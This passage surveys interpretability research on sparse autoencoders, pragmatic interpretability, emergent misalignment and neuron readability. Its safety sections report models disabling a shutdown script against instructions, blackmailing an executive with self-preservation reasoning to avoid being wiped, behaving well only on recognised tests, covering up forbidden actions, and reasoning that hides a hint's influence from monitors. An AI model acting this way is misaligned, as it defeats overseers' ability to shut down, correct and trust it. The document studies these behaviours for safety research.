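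### Do SAEs find a model's basic concepts?

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete set of concepts that can't be divided into smaller ones.

To test whether SAEs were complete, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The smaller SAE's reconstruction improved when a latent added new information and got worse when it duplicated information the SAE already represented. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some concepts altogether, as well as representing others too coarsely.

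To see whether latents divide further, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents as a combination of about four of its own 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, German and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

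The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. It also can't show whether the model represents Einstein as one concept or several. But the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, affects which concepts appear. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist and advised people to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

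### Do SAEs make better probes?

An SAE can lack canonical units and still be useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), another MATS project with Nanda as senior author, tested whether SAEs improve probing. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one that reads raw activations.

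The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging grammar. For each SAE probe, they chose the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

The team tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved the final result. Their imagined practitioner tries every available method on each task, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses only that one on the test. This avoids overstating the SAE probes' performance by selecting the best of many after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

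SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, mislabelled up to half the examples, or tested the probes on text unlike their training data. In one failure, a latent for "living room" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent responded to the English words rather than the idea.

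Several promising results for SAEs disappeared when the team put more effort into the alternatives. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this, using every token raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that this pattern recurred throughout the project, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

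SAEs did expose mistakes in the data. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known test set had labelled as grammatical, and a vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the set's labels were wrong. Logistic regression picked out similar errors, but it had been trained on the faulty labels and was considerably less accurate than the latent on the mislabelled sentences.

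The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Although reconstruction improved over that period, the newer designs were only slightly better for probing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### The DeepMind team's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on Nanda's DeepMind team published their own test. It was separate from the stream's work, although Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both.

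The team built probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a jailbreak disguised it. The main test used kinds of jailbreak and sources of prompts that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on this test. A probe using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, the reverse of what the team had expected from good SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

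The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. This probe too did worse on new kinds of prompt than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to find accidental clues in the data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets, and had removed those clues before training the linear probes. The team thought they could probably have found the clues by other means, given more time.

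The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and move to other topics, including models that reason before answering. They stressed that they had not based the decision on any single result. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering and for removing knowledge, and most of the successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

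### What Nanda now thinks SAEs are for

By December 2025, Nanda and his team had come to regard SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model. They thought a researcher who already knows what to study would usually do better to build a dataset for that purpose and use a simpler method, such as a probe.

Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, including Nanda, used SAEs to discover latents in Gemma 2 models that are active on names the model has learned facts about, and others that are active on unfamiliar names. Steering with an "unknown" latent could make the chat model decline to answer questions about famous people, and steering with a "known" latent could make it invent facts about people who don't exist. The SAE is most valuable for suggesting that a model represents whether a name is familiar, because once someone has that idea, it is easy to label some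 names and train a probe.

Nanda's team values the Ferrando paper more as evidence that SAEs can lead to such findings than for its results on invented facts. This view also fits the harmful-intent result, where the team had labelled data from the start.

### The case for SAEs

In an exchange about the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was the wrong test. Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better, because using only a few concepts doesn't necessarily improve a classifier. On this view, the experiments tested an assumption about classifiers more than they tested SAEs. Another commenter added that an SAE might correctly find the concept the model uses, even if it differs slightly from the human concept defined by the dataset's labels.

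These are good objections to the probes that used only a few latents, but they don't explain why the unrestricted probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse. Evidently it was Nanda who replied to Marks that he had changed his view because of the whole record. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, finding uses for them should not have been so hard.

Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when nobody has data that isolates the thing they want to change. Suppose a classifier has learned to identify people's professions partly from their gender, and every nurse in the training data is a woman. A person could read descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and remove the latents about gender, without any examples of male nurses. Marks and colleagues had shown that this works, but he accepts that deleting gendered words from the text also does well on that task,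 which makes the demonstration less impressive.

Auditing is the application that both he and Nanda's team find promising. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it, which SAEs helped them do. This is close to the problem a safety team would face, since auditors can't build a labelled dataset for a goal they haven't thought of. But Marks said that here too a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, had proved a good alternative, though an outside auditor without that data couldn't use it.

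Research on SAEs has continued in 2026, often using the stream's designs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on BatchTopK to find latents that stay active over different lengths of text. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared a new method with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, both of which identified concepts from a single latent with about 77% accuracy. Chanin still calls SAEs a core interpretability tool. The most reliable measure in that audit is a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Even this test doesn't reliably distinguish versions of the same design, so researchers often can't tell whether a small change to an SAE has helped.

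## What is pragmatic interpretability, and does the evidence favour it?

Pragmatic interpretability means choosing problems for their value to safety, using the simplest method that works and measuring progress with objective tests on today's models. Nanda turned to it from ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network completely or almost completely. The evidence favours the pragmatic approach for safety problems in current models, but it doesn't show that the ambitious aim is hopeless. Findings from late 2026 about individual neurons make that aim look more achievable than it did when Nanda gave it up.

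### What the ambitious approach achieved

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tried to explain everything a single attention head does. They chose a head near the end of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. Earlier researchers had noticed that this head made the correct answer less likely on some narrow tasks, and nobody knew why a model would learn to do that.

The explanation was that the head stops the model from repeating itself too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

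To test this, the team deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the score of the token it was reading. They then measured how far the model's predictions had moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

effect explained = 1 − (D_kept / D_removed)

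Here D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is gone. For example, if D_removed were 0.1000 and D_kept were 0.0231, copy suppression would explain 76.9% of the effect, which is the percentage the team found. On the 1% of text where the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

McDougall and colleagues believed this was the most comprehensive account anyone had given of a component in a language model. It still left almost a quarter of the effect unexplained, and they could not say exactly when the head would suppress a word or how strongly. They also studied only one head, in a small model from 2019.

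The study also showed that deleting part of a network can understate how much that part mattered, because later parts sometimes compensate. In one task, copy suppression accounted for 39% of this compensation, which is called self-repair. Once the deletion stops the copying, a head that suppresses copying has nothing to suppress. Other heads compensated in a different way.

### Nanda's change of view

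Nanda's doubts grew from mid-2024, as his scholars and his DeepMind team got disappointing results from SAEs. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, though he still expected partial understanding to be useful. In December, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues at DeepMind published their case for the pragmatic approach, which Nanda also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

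The team aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, go well. They advise researchers to pick a problem that matters for this aim and then find a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress on the problem. Success on a good proxy task would change the researcher's mind about whether the larger problem had become easier. On a poorly chosen test, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

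Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, despite years of work on them, did no better than ordinary steering at this.

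The 8% may include bad behaviour that the subtraction itself caused, if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment. Nanda's team doubted that this had happened but said it was important to check. They also acknowledged that Lindsey's team works differently from what they recommend, following its curiosity until it understands a behaviour and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. The example is therefore good evidence for simple methods and practical problems, but weaker evidence for choosing a proxy task at the start.

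Nanda's team allows exploration, with a time limit. They try to get a good sign within two weeks that a direction is working. A researcher who reaches the limit without finding a proxy task may extend it once. The limit is meant to prevent months of interesting work that leads nowhere.

The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows how simple the methods can be. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction,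 so confusion may not explain every case.

### Misbehaving models

The stream has also moved towards model biology, the study of high-level properties such as how a model reasons or why it misbehaves. One subject is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in small models by training them on harmful advice, including bad medical advice, which gave researchers examples that take little compute to study.

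Their next paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, appeared at ICLR 2026. Soligo, Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked why a model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. They trained models that were misaligned only in the narrow subject, but they had to penalise changes to the models' answers elsewhere. The general version fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable when they disturbed it. Training therefore seems to favour general misalignment because it is easier to learn. Later research, including *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), cites both papers.

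*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment, but reports that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier papers implied. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this depended on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change. Results from one dataset therefore need checking on others, though none of this refutes the finding that general misalignment is easier to learn.

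Two related lines of work test whether researchers can find what a model conceals. In secret elicitation, researchers train a model to hide something and compare ways of extracting it. One of the best is to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, including Nanda, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that these traces can reveal the subject of the training.

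### Which steps of a model's reasoning matter?

A sentence in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may seem to explain the model's answer but have no effect on it. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Nanda and Conmy measured the effect of each sentence by having the model rewrite its reasoning from that point many times. The sentences with the largest effect tended to be about planning or reconsidering an earlier step.

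*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a well-known blackmail scenario. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The team wanted to know whether these sentences contribute to the blackmail.

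They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. For each sentence, they kept the text before it and generated 100 new continuations. They then compared the outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place with the outcomes when the sentence stayed:

importance = KL(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

A weakness of this measure is that a model may drop an idea and return to it two sentences later. The team therefore removed the idea again each time it came back. They defined the sentence's resilience as the number of removals this took, and recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returned.

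Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two possible outcomes and the model blackmailed the executive 60% of the time with the sentence present, this would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, which is less surprising because a model is unlikely to make a threat without planning it.

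This is evidence against the obvious reading of the blackmail, that the model acts to save itself and says so. But Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. They studied only one scenario and examined only the text, and a motive could affect a model's activations without appearing in its words.

Their second experiment tested a common way of studying reasoning, in which researchers insert a sentence of their own and see whether the answer changes. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. When the team instead generated many continuations from the model and picked one that expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail. Earlier studies that relied on handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much a model's reasoning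 affects what it does.

In the third experiment, the team studied chains of thought that don't mention something that influenced the answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence, the first two sentences and so on into a prompt with no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often.

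This is a mixed result for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. The text does carry the bias, but it may contain no single false sentence for a monitor to catch. The method also takes too much compute to monitor models as they run.

### Three objections

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will miss the most important discoveries. A commenter under the December post argued that curiosity drives major scientific advances and that people usually can't predict how those advances will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

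Nanda's team replied in the post that this might be true, and that some of the field should work this way. But they think curiosity-driven research already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it. Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. Much of this disagreement is about how many people should do each kind of work, and the team's case on that question is weak. They admit they find it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

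A second objection is that proxy metrics crowd out understanding. A critic argued in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work but still have to compete with simpler methods on a metric. In the critic's view, projects survive if they raise the metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, the task might be to find a hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model, or to predict what an intervention will do. The blackmail study fits this description well, since it changed what a reader should believe about the model's motives without beating a benchmark. The objection is stronger for work such as SAE probes, where a method could reveal something true about a model and still perform worse than an ordinary classifier. If the field funded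 only the methods that performed best, it would lose some of that knowledge.

The third complaint is that the field should have seen this coming. A commenter who had left interpretability out of a list of safety research problems in 2021 called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed excessive deference to the field's leading figures. The team concedes part of this in the post, thanking several people who made the same points earlier, but says it could not have been confident in its view of SAEs without testing them on real tasks. Scepticism was reasonable in 2021, but nobody could have used it to predict which methods would fail, or that SAEs would be good at discovering the unexpected.

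### Are neurons readable after all?

The pessimism about reverse-engineering rested partly on the belief that individual neurons respond to a hopeless mix of unrelated things. Several groups now dispute this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence. From preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons that expand to respond to related things, such as one that responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

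Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then described what each neuron does, and another model used these descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

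Work elsewhere supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that they added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron can add the same concept in response to inputs that have little in common. For example, one neuron adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

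Readable neurons would remove one obstacle to reverse-engineering, but large models would still use more neurons for each token than anyone could follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep the increase in error to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

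The case for ambitious interpretability is still stronger than it was in 2023. Explaining one attention head then took a team a whole paper, whereas agents can now describe neurons in bulk. But thousands of partly accurate descriptions may not add up to an accurate account of a model. The 73% figure covers only strong activations of single neurons, and small errors could accumulate when a researcher combines many descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

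Nanda does not appear to have responded publicly to the neuron findings, but his team wrote in 2025 that they would welcome any complex method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, that verifiably helped with an important proxy task. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on such tasks in the second part of their study. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. By the pragmatic standard, neurons are already useful, particularly when nobody has labelled data, but they have not replaced simpler tools.

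### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly tried to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science.

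Two leading teams have therefore reached similar conclusions, but not independently. Lindsey commented on drafts of the DeepMind post, and both teams work for companies that need to check new models before releasing them. The announcement argues mostly from urgency, since models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. It doesn't say that the neuron findings are wrong or that full understanding is impossible.

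One of Lindsey's reasons also complicates the pragmatic case. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown investigation and the blackmail study both relied on models writing down the relevant thoughts. If newer models do this less, researchers will more often have to examine activations, even for practical problems. Better knowledge of what neurons do would then be more useful to the pragmatic programme too.
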